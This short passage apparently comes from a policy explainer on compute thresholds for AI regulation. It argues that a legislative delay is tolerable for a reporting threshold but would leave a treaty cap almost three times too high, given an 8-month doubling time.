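The department can only recommend changes, however, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature passes a new law. That process is public, so developers will usually have months of warning. The delay is tolerable for a threshold that triggers reports, but with an 8-month doubling time, a treaty cap would be almost three times too high after a year's wait for new legislation.
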